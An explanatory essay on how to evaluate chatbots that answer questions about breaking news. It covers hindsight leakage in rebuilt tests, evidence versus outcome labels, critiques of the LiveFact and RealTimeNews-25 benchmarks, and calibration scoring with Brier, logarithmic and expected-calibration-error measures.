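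Even when the pages are frozen at a past date, a search tool can use later information. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a set of documents fixed and changed only whether the tool's record of past searches included later ones. Access to the later searches raised the share of relevant documents the tool found by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The test did not involve news, but the same risk applies to any search tool that learns from its users.

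The other way to recreate the information available at the time is to search the live web and filter the results. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 forecasting questions. It limited each search to the day before the answer came out, then had a second model read every result and remove any that mentioned later events. The second model never saw the question or the answer, so it could not favor pages that pointed to the correct answer.

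Ma and colleagues then audited a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter. An AI model flagged 137 of them, or 1.37%, as containing later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 unflagged results. The leak rate per result is low, but each attempt at a question used several results, about seven in the runs for which the paper gives totals. If leaks were spread at random, around 9% of attempts would still include at least one.

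The filter also removed a lot of evidence, keeping only 40–43% of the results. In a separate comparison, four models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher out of 100 with the date limit alone. Part of that difference comes from hindsight and part from the loss of legitimate pages. The filter was designed to drop schedules and speculation about later dates, and it once removed a page from September 2025 after wrongly judging that date to be later than April 2026. The reviewing model in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) was less strict, withholding only 16% of the pages that had passed Google's date limit.

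Two further weaknesses matter more for breaking news than for forecasting. First, a limit measured in days is too coarse. One OracleProto question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, and a race report naming them appeared on the last permitted day. Second, a filter cannot restore earlier versions of a page. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that the original version of an updated article may have pointed to the wrong answer, so removing the article makes the test easier. Such mistaken early reports are a large part of what a chatbot has to deal with during breaking news.

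Live questioning avoids these problems, but someone has to be ready when news breaks, and nobody can repeat the test on models released later. Comparisons are fair only between systems that receive the same question at about the same time. Rebuilt tests are still useful for rough comparisons while a company is developing a model, but the main score in an evaluation of breaking news should come from live answers.

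### What a live run must store

Since nobody can rerun a live test, the record has to contain everything that a later reader would need to judge the answer.

| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time of the question and the answer, to the minute and with the time zone | The evidence can change within an hour, as it did on the morning of Maduro's capture |
| Exact question, including any image or link, and the language and country | Wording can affect whether a chatbot searches, and location can affect what it finds |
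| Model name and full version | A company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name |
| Product or developer interface, and the account settings | The two can behave differently, and companies have objected to tests that used the developer interface |
| Whether search ran, and the queries it sent | This separates a failure to search from a failure to find anything |
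| Every source returned, with a saved copy of each page | The page behind a link may say something different tomorrow |
| Full answer, including refusals and error messages | A one-word label loses the caveats, and leaving out failed attempts can flatter a system |

The evaluator also has to save evidence that the chatbot did not find, because the information state includes everything public. The evaluator therefore searches independently while the chatbot answers, and keeps copies of news agency reports, official statements and the original post. Without these copies, nobody could later tell whether a chatbot that answered "This cannot be confirmed yet" was rightly cautious or had missed a report.

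Some gaps in the records will remain. Ma and colleagues could not tell from their records whether a company had updated a model between runs or supplied it with information through a hidden cache or search. If a product does not show whether it searched, the evaluator should record "unknown", not "no search".

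## Deciding what the right answer was, then and later

After saving the answers and pages, the evaluator needs two answer keys to decide what the chatbot should have replied. An *evidence label* is the verdict (true, false or not yet verifiable) that the information state supports at a stated time. An *outcome label* is the verdict people reach once reliable evidence has settled the claim.

A claim has one outcome label, but it needs a new evidence label each time the evaluator asks a chatbot about it. Suppose a post at 9:00 reports that a bridge has collapsed. At 9:10 the post is the only evidence, so the evidence label is "not yet verifiable". By 11:00 the transport ministry has confirmed the collapse, and the label is "true". A chatbot that replies "This cannot be confirmed yet" both times is right at 9:10 and wrong at 11:00. An evaluator who had only the outcome label would mark both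 replies wrong, and would mark a chatbot correct for announcing the collapse at 9:10 based on one post.

The table crosses the chatbot's early answer with both labels.

| Evidence label when asked | Outcome label | Chatbot answers "true" | Chatbot answers "false" | Chatbot answers "not yet verifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Justified and correct | Plain error | Too cautious |
| True | False | Reasonable error | Lucky guess | Too cautious, but lucky |
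| False | False | Plain error | Justified and correct | Too cautious |
| False | True | Lucky guess | Reasonable error | Too cautious, but lucky |
| Not yet verifiable | True | Lucky guess | Unlucky guess | Justified caution |
| Not yet verifiable | False | Unlucky guess | Lucky guess | Justified caution |
| Not yet verifiable | Still unsettled | Premature verdict | Premature verdict | Justified caution |

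Where an answer falls in the table depends on how much evidence the evaluator requires. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2013 case in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that the White House had been bombed and Barack Obama injured, which alarmed the stock markets. If the evaluator accepts one news agency as sufficient, the evidence label before the report was exposed as false is "true", and a chatbot that repeated it made a reasonable error. If the evaluator requires a second, independent source, the label is "not yet verifiable" and the same reply is an unlucky guess.

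The evaluator therefore has to write the standard down before the test starts. The stricter standard seems better for breaking news. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organizations' posts usually sounded certain and came with evidence, yet often turned out to be unverified and led to false rumors. The drawback is that some accurate reports stay labeled "not yet verifiable" for longer, and a chatbot that trusts a single good report looks rash. If the choice of standard changes which chatbot scores best, readers need to see both results.

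### Where the "unverified" label comes from

Journalists were labeling rumors true, false or unverified long before anyone tested chatbots on them. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, Silverman (2015) tracked how news sites handled unconfirmed stories. The database behind that work became a public website called Emergent, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. Ferreira and Vlachos, in *Emergent*, turned the database into a research dataset of 300 rumored claims and 2,595 news articles, with each claim given one of the three labels by journalists.

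The dataset also records whether each article supports the claim, opposes it or merely repeats it. This helps anyone setting evidence labels, because ten articles that repeat one post provide no more evidence than the post itself.

Unlike Emergent's labels, the PHEME dataset built by Zubiaga and colleagues shows when a rumor stopped being unverified. They collected Twitter conversations about nine news stories from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Sydney siege, and studied 330 conversations that began with a rumor. Once the facts were clear, journalists decided how each rumor had turned out and looked for the "resolving tweet", the post that settled it. The rumor counts as unverified before that post and as true or false afterwards.

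Of the 330 rumors, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified. The median true rumor took about two hours to settle, while the median false one took over 14. A likely reason is that officials, witnesses and footage soon confirm a real event, whereas showing that something did not happen takes longer.

The exact times are uncertain. The journalists found a resolving tweet for only 129 of the 227 rumors that proved true or false, and the conversations with a resolving tweet came from just 41 stories. Some of the other rumors may have been settled outside Twitter or after the collection ended, so the typical lag across all the rumors could be longer.

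Most true rumors in PHEME were settled within five hours, while many false ones were still open after ten. If this pattern holds today, a growing share of unsettled claims will be false as the hours pass. A chatbot that calls every unsettled claim false would then score well on outcome labels at the ten-hour mark just by guessing. Evidence labels would mark those answers wrong, because the evidence available at that point had not settled the claims.

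### Testing LiveFact

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test that uses both kinds of label. They collected stories from the World section of Google News every day in November 2025, for a total of 737 events. They then searched for coverage of each event and made three sets of evidence: everything published up to three days before the headline, up to the day of the headline, and up to three days after it.

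OpenAI's o4-mini used all the evidence for each event to generate roughly six claims, some real, some fake and some ambiguous, for a total of 4,392. The researchers reviewed the claims. Each model under test then received a claim, a short background note and one of the three sets of evidence, and had to label the claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous".

LiveFact scores answers in two modes. Classification Mode uses the outcome label, which never changes, while Inference Mode uses the evidence label, which the reviewers set separately for each cut. They labeled 3,698 claims ambiguous at the earliest cut, 1,598 on the day of the headline and 1,489 three days later.

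Both modes appear to score the same answers, since the formulas define only one answer per claim and cut. In a second round of data, from December 2025, the two keys have identical totals at the last cut, and all eight models have identical scores in both modes.

The table shows some of the November results, with an imaginary program that always answers "ambiguous" added for comparison. Macro F1 gives each label equal weight, however rare it is.

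| Model | Accuracy at earliest cut, by evidence label | Macro F1 at earliest cut, by evidence label | Accuracy at earliest cut, by outcome label | Accuracy at last cut, by evidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 0.30 | about 34% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 0.61 | 45.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 0.64 | 47.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7% | 0.60 | 40.7% | 50.1% |
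| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 0.54 | 52.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23.7% | 0.34 | 44.9% | 69.4% |

At the earliest cut, the program that always answers "ambiguous" is more accurate than every model Xu and colleagues tested, because 3,698 of the 4,392 labels are "ambiguous". They report macro F1 for that reason. The program's F1 scores are 0.91 for "ambiguous" and zero for the other two labels, which average to a macro F1 of 0.30, less than half of GPT-5.2's.

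Their measure of caution does less to guard against models that hedge on everything. They define a model's "reasoning gap" as its early accuracy scored against the evidence label minus its early accuracy scored against the outcome label. They call models with a large gap "uncertainty aware", and Llama-3.1-8B has one of the largest, at 38 points. But the program that always answers "ambiguous" has a gap of about 51 points. Llama-3.1-8B also reaches only 50% accuracy once the evidence is in, so its early caution is little indication that it can tell sufficient evidence from insufficient. Evaluators should consider caution before the evidence arrives together with accuracy afterwards.

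The overall ranking has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues average 12 scores per model, and Qwen3-235B comes first with 72.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 71.5. Two of the 12 score the earliest answers by outcome label, which rewards lucky guesses, and the researchers warn that a high score there often reflects "clairvoyant guessing". Averaging only the six scores based on evidence labels puts GPT-5.2 first, with 76.0 to Qwen3-235B's 74.0.

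The December round shows the same pattern. Always answering "ambiguous" would have been right for 83.7% of the 4,222 claims at the earliest cut, while the best of the eight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right for 82.8%. *LiveFact* (2026) has since added claims from January and February 2026, but the models in both published rounds are now old.

### How close LiveFact comes to breaking news

LiveFact's earliest cut usually falls before the event has happened. A model can answer "ambiguous" there just by checking that none of the headlines mention the event, which is useful but easier than weighing a rumor against conflicting early reports. The next cut includes everything published on the day of the headline, and by then the reviewers considered nearly all the claims settled. Only about 125 of the roughly 2,900 claims that are ultimately real or fake were still labeled "ambiguous".

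The hours in between, when people are asking chatbots what is going on, are missing. In PHEME, the median true rumor went from unverified to settled within two hours. Xu and colleagues chose whole days because web pages often give only a date, and finer steps would make hindsight leakage more likely. That is sensible for a test they rebuild from search results, but a live test with saved pages can use hours or minutes.

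The claims are also artificial. No one was spreading the fake ones, which o4-mini invented after reading the coverage. Many of the ambiguous ones attach a motive to a real event, because the instructions asked for unverifiable intentions, causes and small details. One claim labeled "ambiguous" in the January *LiveFact* data is that a ship seized by Finland had cut a Baltic Sea cable as part of a Russian intelligence operation. An investigation might settle that one. Another is that Berlin's mayor played tennis during a blackout as "a deliberate attempt to project an image of normalcy", which probably nobody will ever settle. A good reply to the cable claim would say that the answer isn't known yet, and perhaps who is investigating. For the tennis claim, the chatbot should explain that this is an interpretation and that waiting won't help.

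LiveFact's method of labeling fakes has a further problem. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answered "fake" for 83.2% of the 1,390 claims labeled "fake" on the day of the headline, "ambiguous" for 10.6% and "real" for only three claims. It gave no answer for another 6%. The researchers conclude that strong models now err mainly by being too cautious.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" because the coverage did not clearly support this. Xu and colleagues count that as a mistake because they say the evidence contradicted the claim. But LiveFact gives models only headlines, outlet names and dates, and it is hard to see how those could rule out a private demand. The claim is fake because o4-mini made it up, but on the evidence GPT-5.2 had, "ambiguous"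 looks like the right answer. If other fakes have the same problem, GPT-5.2 is less overcautious than the figures suggest.

### A test with outcome labels only

RealTimeNews-25 labels each item only as real or fake and has no evidence labels. In *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected news from June 2024 to September 2025 and had a language model turn some of it into fakes by changing names, places, dates, facts or style. In one fake, a report that Germany's president would dismiss Chancellor Scholz became a report that France's president would dismiss a "Prime Minister Dupont". The set has 1,963 real items and 1,524 fake ones.

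Wei and colleagues hid each item's original source from the search, to imitate a story that no major outlet has confirmed. When they checked 100 of the items by hand, they found no reliable evidence for 37, compared with 15 to 21 in three older collections. The best answer for those 37 would presumably be "not yet verifiable", but the test has no such label.

Their own system, EASE, is designed to give a verdict anyway, in up to three steps:

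1. It searches the web, and a model judges whether the results are good enough to decide the question. If they are, EASE bases its verdict on them.
2. If they are not, a language model reasons from general knowledge. This works when a story contains an obvious mistake, such as the wrong capital for Venezuela.
3. If that reasoning also looks unreliable, EASE judges the story by its emotional tone.

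EASE was right on 75.6% of items, and the best rival, an automated fact-checking system called DEFAME, on 69.8%. But DEFAME answered "not enough information" for 45.6% of items, and Wei and colleagues counted every such answer as "fake", which made it correct if the item was fake and wrong if it was real. This rule may explain EASE's lead, which comes entirely from real items. EASE's F1 score on those was 0.779 to DEFAME's 0.658, while on fake items the two were nearly equal, at 0.728 and 0.729. Some of the lead may instead reflect better searching, but the test cannot show how much.

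The third step is the most worrying for breaking news. In a trial on fresh stories, EASE found conflicting evidence about a post describing a blackout in Barcelona, and labelled the post fake because of phrases like "terrifying" and "total silence". The verdict matched the outcome label, but it counts as a lucky guess under the table at the start of this section, because somebody caught in a real blackout might well write the same way. Judging by tone also led EASE to accept a calmly worded false claim that climate change does not make hurricanes more dangerous.

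Alone, the tone step was right 53.5% of the time, less than the 56% a program would get on the full set by calling everything real. Yet removing it from EASE cut accuracy from 75.6% to 65.9%. Tone may help with the leftover cases, or it may pick up traces of the rewriting, since the model that made the fakes sometimes changed their style. Wei and colleagues don't mention a date limit on the searches, so EASE may have had evidence published after a story broke.

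### Who fixes the labels, and when

Different people should set the evidence labels and the outcome labels. The people setting the evidence labels should work from the saved pages soon after each question, before anyone knows how the story ends. PHEME's journalists and LiveFact's reviewers worked afterwards, which is the right time to establish an outcome, but people who know the outcome find it hard to judge what was uncertain beforehand.

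Two people should decide each label independently, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and a third should settle disagreements. The evaluator should publish how often the first two disagreed and keep the disputed claims in the test. Xu and colleagues instead discarded any claim on which reviewers could not agree after three rounds, and had the model write another. That does little harm when the claims are invented, but in a live test it would remove the claims whose evidence was hardest to interpret.

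Claims that combine several facts cause avoidable labeling problems. Two January LiveFact claims, both labeled "real", describe the same blackout in Berlin. In one it affected 45,000 households and in the other up to 45,000 residents, which can hardly both be right. Evaluators can label the number separately from the cause if they split such claims when registering them.

The evaluator should fix the outcome of every claim the same length of time after registration, such as 30 days, and announce that period in advance. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to wait longer on claims that would help a favored chatbot. Closing too early also distorts the results. If PHEME's journalists had stopped after five hours, they would have resolved most of the true rumors but few of the false ones. On the closing date, the evaluator labels each claim true, false or unsettled, and records the deciding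 evidence and when it appeared.

Some outcomes will later turn out to be wrong or premature. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made, and in May it reversed the policy. An evaluator who had used that policy as an answer key in March 2021 would have labeled the claim "false". After the reversal, the evaluator should have changed the label to "unsettled", because the reversal did not show that the claim was true. "Man-made" and "came from a laboratory" may also need different labels, because a natural virus could escape from a laboratory.

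Such a reversal is a reason to review the evidence label, but is not enough on its own to change it. If important new evidence appeared between March and May, a label of "false" for March could stand, and a chatbot that agreed with it made a reasonable error. If the evidence available in March did not justify "false", the label was a mistake and the chatbot was overconfident. The evaluator has to check the saved pages to find out which is the case.

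When evaluators revise a label, they should record the date and the reason, and keep the old label on record. They should then rescore every system with the new labels, since a chatbot scored with the March labels can't be compared with one scored with the June labels. Reversals like Facebook's are also less likely to distort a result if the final label doesn't depend on a platform's policy or a single fact-checker.

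### Reporting claims that remain unsettled

PHEME's journalists never established an outcome for 31% of their rumors, so a live test will probably include many unsettled claims. Leaving these out of the score without saying so would hide how much is still unknown.

Suppose a chatbot gives firm verdicts on 100 claims. By the closing date 60 have settled, and the chatbot was right on 48 of them, or 80%. If its verdicts on the other 40 all prove wrong, its accuracy over all 100 claims will be 48%. If they all prove right, it will be 88%. In general, with N claims, of which U are unsettled, and R correct verdicts so far:

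- lowest possible accuracy = R / N
- highest possible accuracy = (R + U) / N

The two differ by U / N, the share of claims that are unsettled. A bigger test narrows this gap only if a larger share of its claims settle.

Claims that take longer to settle differ from those settled quickly, so the chatbot's 80% accuracy on the settled claims may not hold for the rest. Suppose 45 of the settled claims were true and 15 were false, and the chatbot was right on 40 of the true ones (89%) and 8 of the false ones (53%). If the 40 unsettled claims turn out to be 10 true and 30 false, and the chatbot does equally well on each type, it will get about 25 of them right, for a final accuracy of about 73%. Because this estimate depends on a guess about the mix of true and false claims, it should be reported with the range of 48% to 88%, not in place of it.

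A comparison between two chatbots can be more certain than these wide ranges for each one. Suppose chatbot A has the results above and chatbot B was right on 40 of the same 60 settled claims. B's range is 40% to 80%, which overlaps heavily with A's. But if A and B gave the same verdict on 35 of the 40 unsettled claims, those 35 will affect both scores equally. Each of the other five can change A's lead of eight by only one claim, so A will finish at least three ahead however they are settled.

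## Scoring stated confidence after the facts are known

Counting correct verdicts gives "probably true" and "certainly true" the same score. If the claim proves false, each counts as one mistake, although "certainly true" has probably misled more readers. To score them differently, the evaluator has to convert each answer into a probability that the claim is true and compare it with the outcome label.

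### Turning an answer into a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a chatbot is to ask for one after it has replied in its own words: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that this claim is true?" Asking this second keeps the request for a number from changing the first reply. Asking only "How confident are you?" can lead to the wrong number. A chatbot that is "90% confident" in the verdict "false" gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, but the evaluator may record 90%.

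Another method assigns a value to each hedge in the chatbot's reply, such as 70% for "likely". The evaluator can also ask the chatbot the same question in ten separate conversations and record 80% if eight replies call the claim true. Some researchers use token probabilities, which a model computes for each possible next piece of text, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold these for their leading models.

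According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Evaluators should therefore report how they measured confidence.

The confidence levels that models state tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so they give little help in deciding which answers to trust. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a test of older models, every model stated confidence well above 80%, in multiples of five, whether or not its answer was right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

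Repeated questions avoid that problem, but the replies can all give the same wrong answer, as *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) warns. This seems especially likely in breaking news. If the top search result is a mistaken early report, ten searches may all find it, and the evaluator will record 100%. There is some evidence for the method. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, and the result was better calibrated than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets. But claims in such datasets usually have a settled answer, so consistent replies are more likely to be right than they would be in the first hour of a story.

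### How reliable stated probabilities are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles, because their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34%, but the true chance was under 10%.

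Because unsettled claims are hard, we would expect models to be overconfident about them too, but Michael and colleagues did not test any such claims. The models they tested are also old. The five that companies market as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the age questions than the other six.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, while five models did worse than a program that guesses blindly and states 25% confidence each time. A quarter of the questions asked for facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these the stronger models usually gave 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, and were in fact right more often than that.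 This is an encouraging sign that models can state low confidence when they lack evidence. It is still an easier test than a rumor, because a question about a kiosk doesn't come with a dozen posts that all give the same wrong color.

Forecasting tests more closely resemble breaking news, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are asked. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reported in mid-2026 that several systems had probably matched them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The result is good evidence that the best systems can produce useful probabilities, but those systems search, weigh and combine forecasts in several stages, which is much more than an ordinary chatbot does when it answers "is this true?" in under a minute.

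### What readers take a hedge to mean

Few users ask for a percentage, so an evaluator who wants to know what people took from a reply has to interpret its words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table for this purpose in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They pooled older psychology studies to give 115 phrases a value between 0 and 1, each based on 336 human ratings on average. "Impossible" is 0, "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. If an answer contains several such phrases, they average the values.

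They then checked whether higher values went with correct answers in eight pairings of a model and a question set. The values predicted correctness better than chance in seven pairings, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Models do not always use these words as people do.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but gave "possible" about 51 out of 100 on average, compared with about 37 for people. They also disagreed with each other more about "possible" than about any other expression. The human value is better for measuring what a reply conveyed to readers, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model rates the claim would do better to ask it directly for a number.

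Even the human value is an average of very different readings. The probability people assign to "possible" ranges from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), and people take the same hedge to mean a higher probability when the event would have severe consequences. "Possibly dozens dead" may therefore sound more probable than "possibly a road closure".

It is hard to assign a confidence level to a statement with no hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives an example in which five people rated the bare sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" between 70 and 85, below the 85 to 95 they gave a sentence starting "I'm positive". Coding every plain statement as 100% would assign more confidence than those readers did. But people may act on a plain statement more readily than their ratings suggest.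 In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that participants chose to rely on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time without looking the matter up, and they cite evidence that people rely on plain answers even more.

Readers may not notice hedges at all. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, described the replies as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a model's internal confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the judgments of people who read its explanations. A reply can therefore mislead even when its stated probability is good, so it is worth scoring the reply as well as the probability.

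Human raters also disagree about how much certainty a reply expresses. Rathi and colleagues asked three raters per language to sort answers into weak, moderate and strong certainty. The raters' agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a similar check on Grok. Two coders sorted 100 of its replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and agreed on 84. Both gave a plain "true" or "false" to 72 replies, and they agreed on 71 of those, or 99%. On the other 28, where at least one coder saw a mixed or declined answer, they agreed on only 13. The grouping itself creates part of this gap, because a reply that one coder calls "true" and the other "mixed" can only fall in the second group. Still, the coders hardly ever confused true with false, and nearly all their disagreement was over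 whether Grok had given a plain verdict.

That is a problem for a breaking-news test, where hedged replies are often right. Having a language model code the replies does not solve it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used one to turn hedges into numbers and found its readings sensible. But when Wack and Warren had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort the same 100 replies, it agreed with each person on 74 of them, and it labeled only one reply "declined", while the two people labeled seven and six that way. Hedged replies therefore need two independent coders, as evidence labels do, and the evaluator should rescore the test with the second person's codes to see whether the ranking changes.

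### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once each claim has a probability and an outcome, scoring is simple arithmetic. Let p be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if it proved true and 0 if it proved false.

- Brier score = the average of (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score = the average of −ln(p) for true claims and −ln(1 − p) for false ones

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a chatbot gives each of ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and six prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the chatbot had said 60% each time, the score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Even saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25, would have been better than saying 90%.

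Both scores reward honest probabilities, a property that statisticians call *proper*. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a probability q of being true, and the chatbot states p. Its expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The chatbot can't control the second part. The first part is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away in either direction, so the chatbot can't improve its expected score by stating more or less confidence than it has. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q.

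A plausible alternative, averaging the gap between p and y without squaring it, lacks this property. In the example, the chatbot that said 60% would score 0.48 and the one that said 90% would do better, at 0.42. Saying 100% would get the best score, 0.40. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on this measure would therefore teach it to sound certain.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. Giving a false claim a 99% chance of being true brings a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. The logarithmic score is useful if certainty about a falsehood is the worst failure, but a single answer can decide the result of the whole test. For chatbots that often say 100%, the Brier score is the more practical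 main measure. An evaluator who also reports the logarithmic score can treat answers above 99% as 99% and those below 1% as 1%, and should announce this in advance.

Refusals also need a score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that decline hard questions. For a true-or-false claim, the equivalent is 50% confidence, which adds 0.25 to the total.

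### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones. To separate the two, put all the claims with the same stated probability into one group. The score then splits exactly:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that proved true, with larger groups counting for more. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap, weighted the same way, between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole test, called the base rate. It is high when the chatbot has separated claims that mostly prove true from claims that mostly prove false. *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the claims.

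The table applies the split to four imaginary chatbots, each judging the same ten claims. Six of the claims are true (four of the first five and two of the last five), so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
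| 80% for the first five, 40% for the last five | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 90% for the first five, 10% for the last five | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that gives every claim 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which of the ten claims to believe. The third chatbot is equally well calibrated and also separates the likelier claims from the less likely ones, so it scores best. The fourth separates them just as well, but its probabilities are too extreme, so it scores slightly worse than the one that always gives 60%.

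Real models can come close to the uninformative case. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 predict the results of American football games over nine weeks. On average, it estimated that 67.1% of its picks would be right, and 66.4% were, which is excellent calibration. Those averages would be the same even if it couldn't tell which picks were more likely to be right, so Cash and colleagues measured that ability separately.

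A chatbot's Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score for always stating the base rate, which equals the uncertainty. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes this comparison for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On events after the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 without web search. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, which is a stricter benchmark than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. The best of the four improved on the base rate's score by only about 15%. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than the base rate.

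This comparison is slightly too strict, because Li, Li and Cong calculated the base rate from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known beforehand. An evaluator who repeats a test every month could use the previous month's base rate instead. Scores from tests with different base rates are not comparable. A chatbot that scored 0.15 would be doing badly on PolitiFact's mix of 11% true claims, where always answering 11% scores 0.098, but it would be doing well on a balanced list.

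### Calibration error and its faults in small tests

The most common measure of calibration alone is *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, ignoring its sign. Then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it:

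Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |average stated probability − share true|

In the example, saying 90% for all ten claims gives an error of 0.30, and saying 60% gives zero. The measure is easy to understand, but a chatbot can get a perfect score by repeating the base rate. The score also depends on where the bins begin and end, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out within a bin but add up across bins. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for answers of exactly 100%, which is sensible for models that often give that answer.

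More seriously, chance alone produces a large error in a small test. Even if each of ten claims has a 70% chance of being true, exactly seven will prove true only about 27% of the time. Any other result counts as miscalibration, and because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling out. For a perfectly calibrated chatbot whose answers fall evenly across ten bins, the expected error is about 0.10 with 100 claims, 0.06 with 300 and 0.03 with 1,000.

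*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on forecasts of 287 events, with web search. Their Brier scores were close, at about 0.173 and 0.181, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about the same error as GPT-6 Astra by chance, so the test gives no clear sign that GPT-6 Astra is miscalibrated. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Claude's error, although an error of that size would have been unremarkable in a test of 100 claims.

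The evaluator should also report the direction of the error, which absolute gaps don't show. The average stated probability minus the share of true claims is positive if the chatbot's probabilities are too high on average and negative if they are too low. This figure can miss overconfidence. If a chatbot gives a probability of 100% for half the claims and 0% for the rest, and is right half the time in each group, the difference is zero. To detect this overconfidence, the evaluator can first convert each answer into confidence in the verdict the chatbot favored, so that a 10% chance of being true becomes 90% confidence in "false". The chatbot in the first example is then 100% confident but right only 50% of the time. For true-or-false claims, the Brier score is the same with or without this conversion.

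### Averaging the score over time

A chatbot's probability for a claim should change as evidence arrives, so asking once measures its confidence at only one moment. The evaluator can ask again at set times after registering the claim and average the scores. Repeating the question until the claim is settled distorts the result, because true rumors tend to be settled much sooner than false ones.

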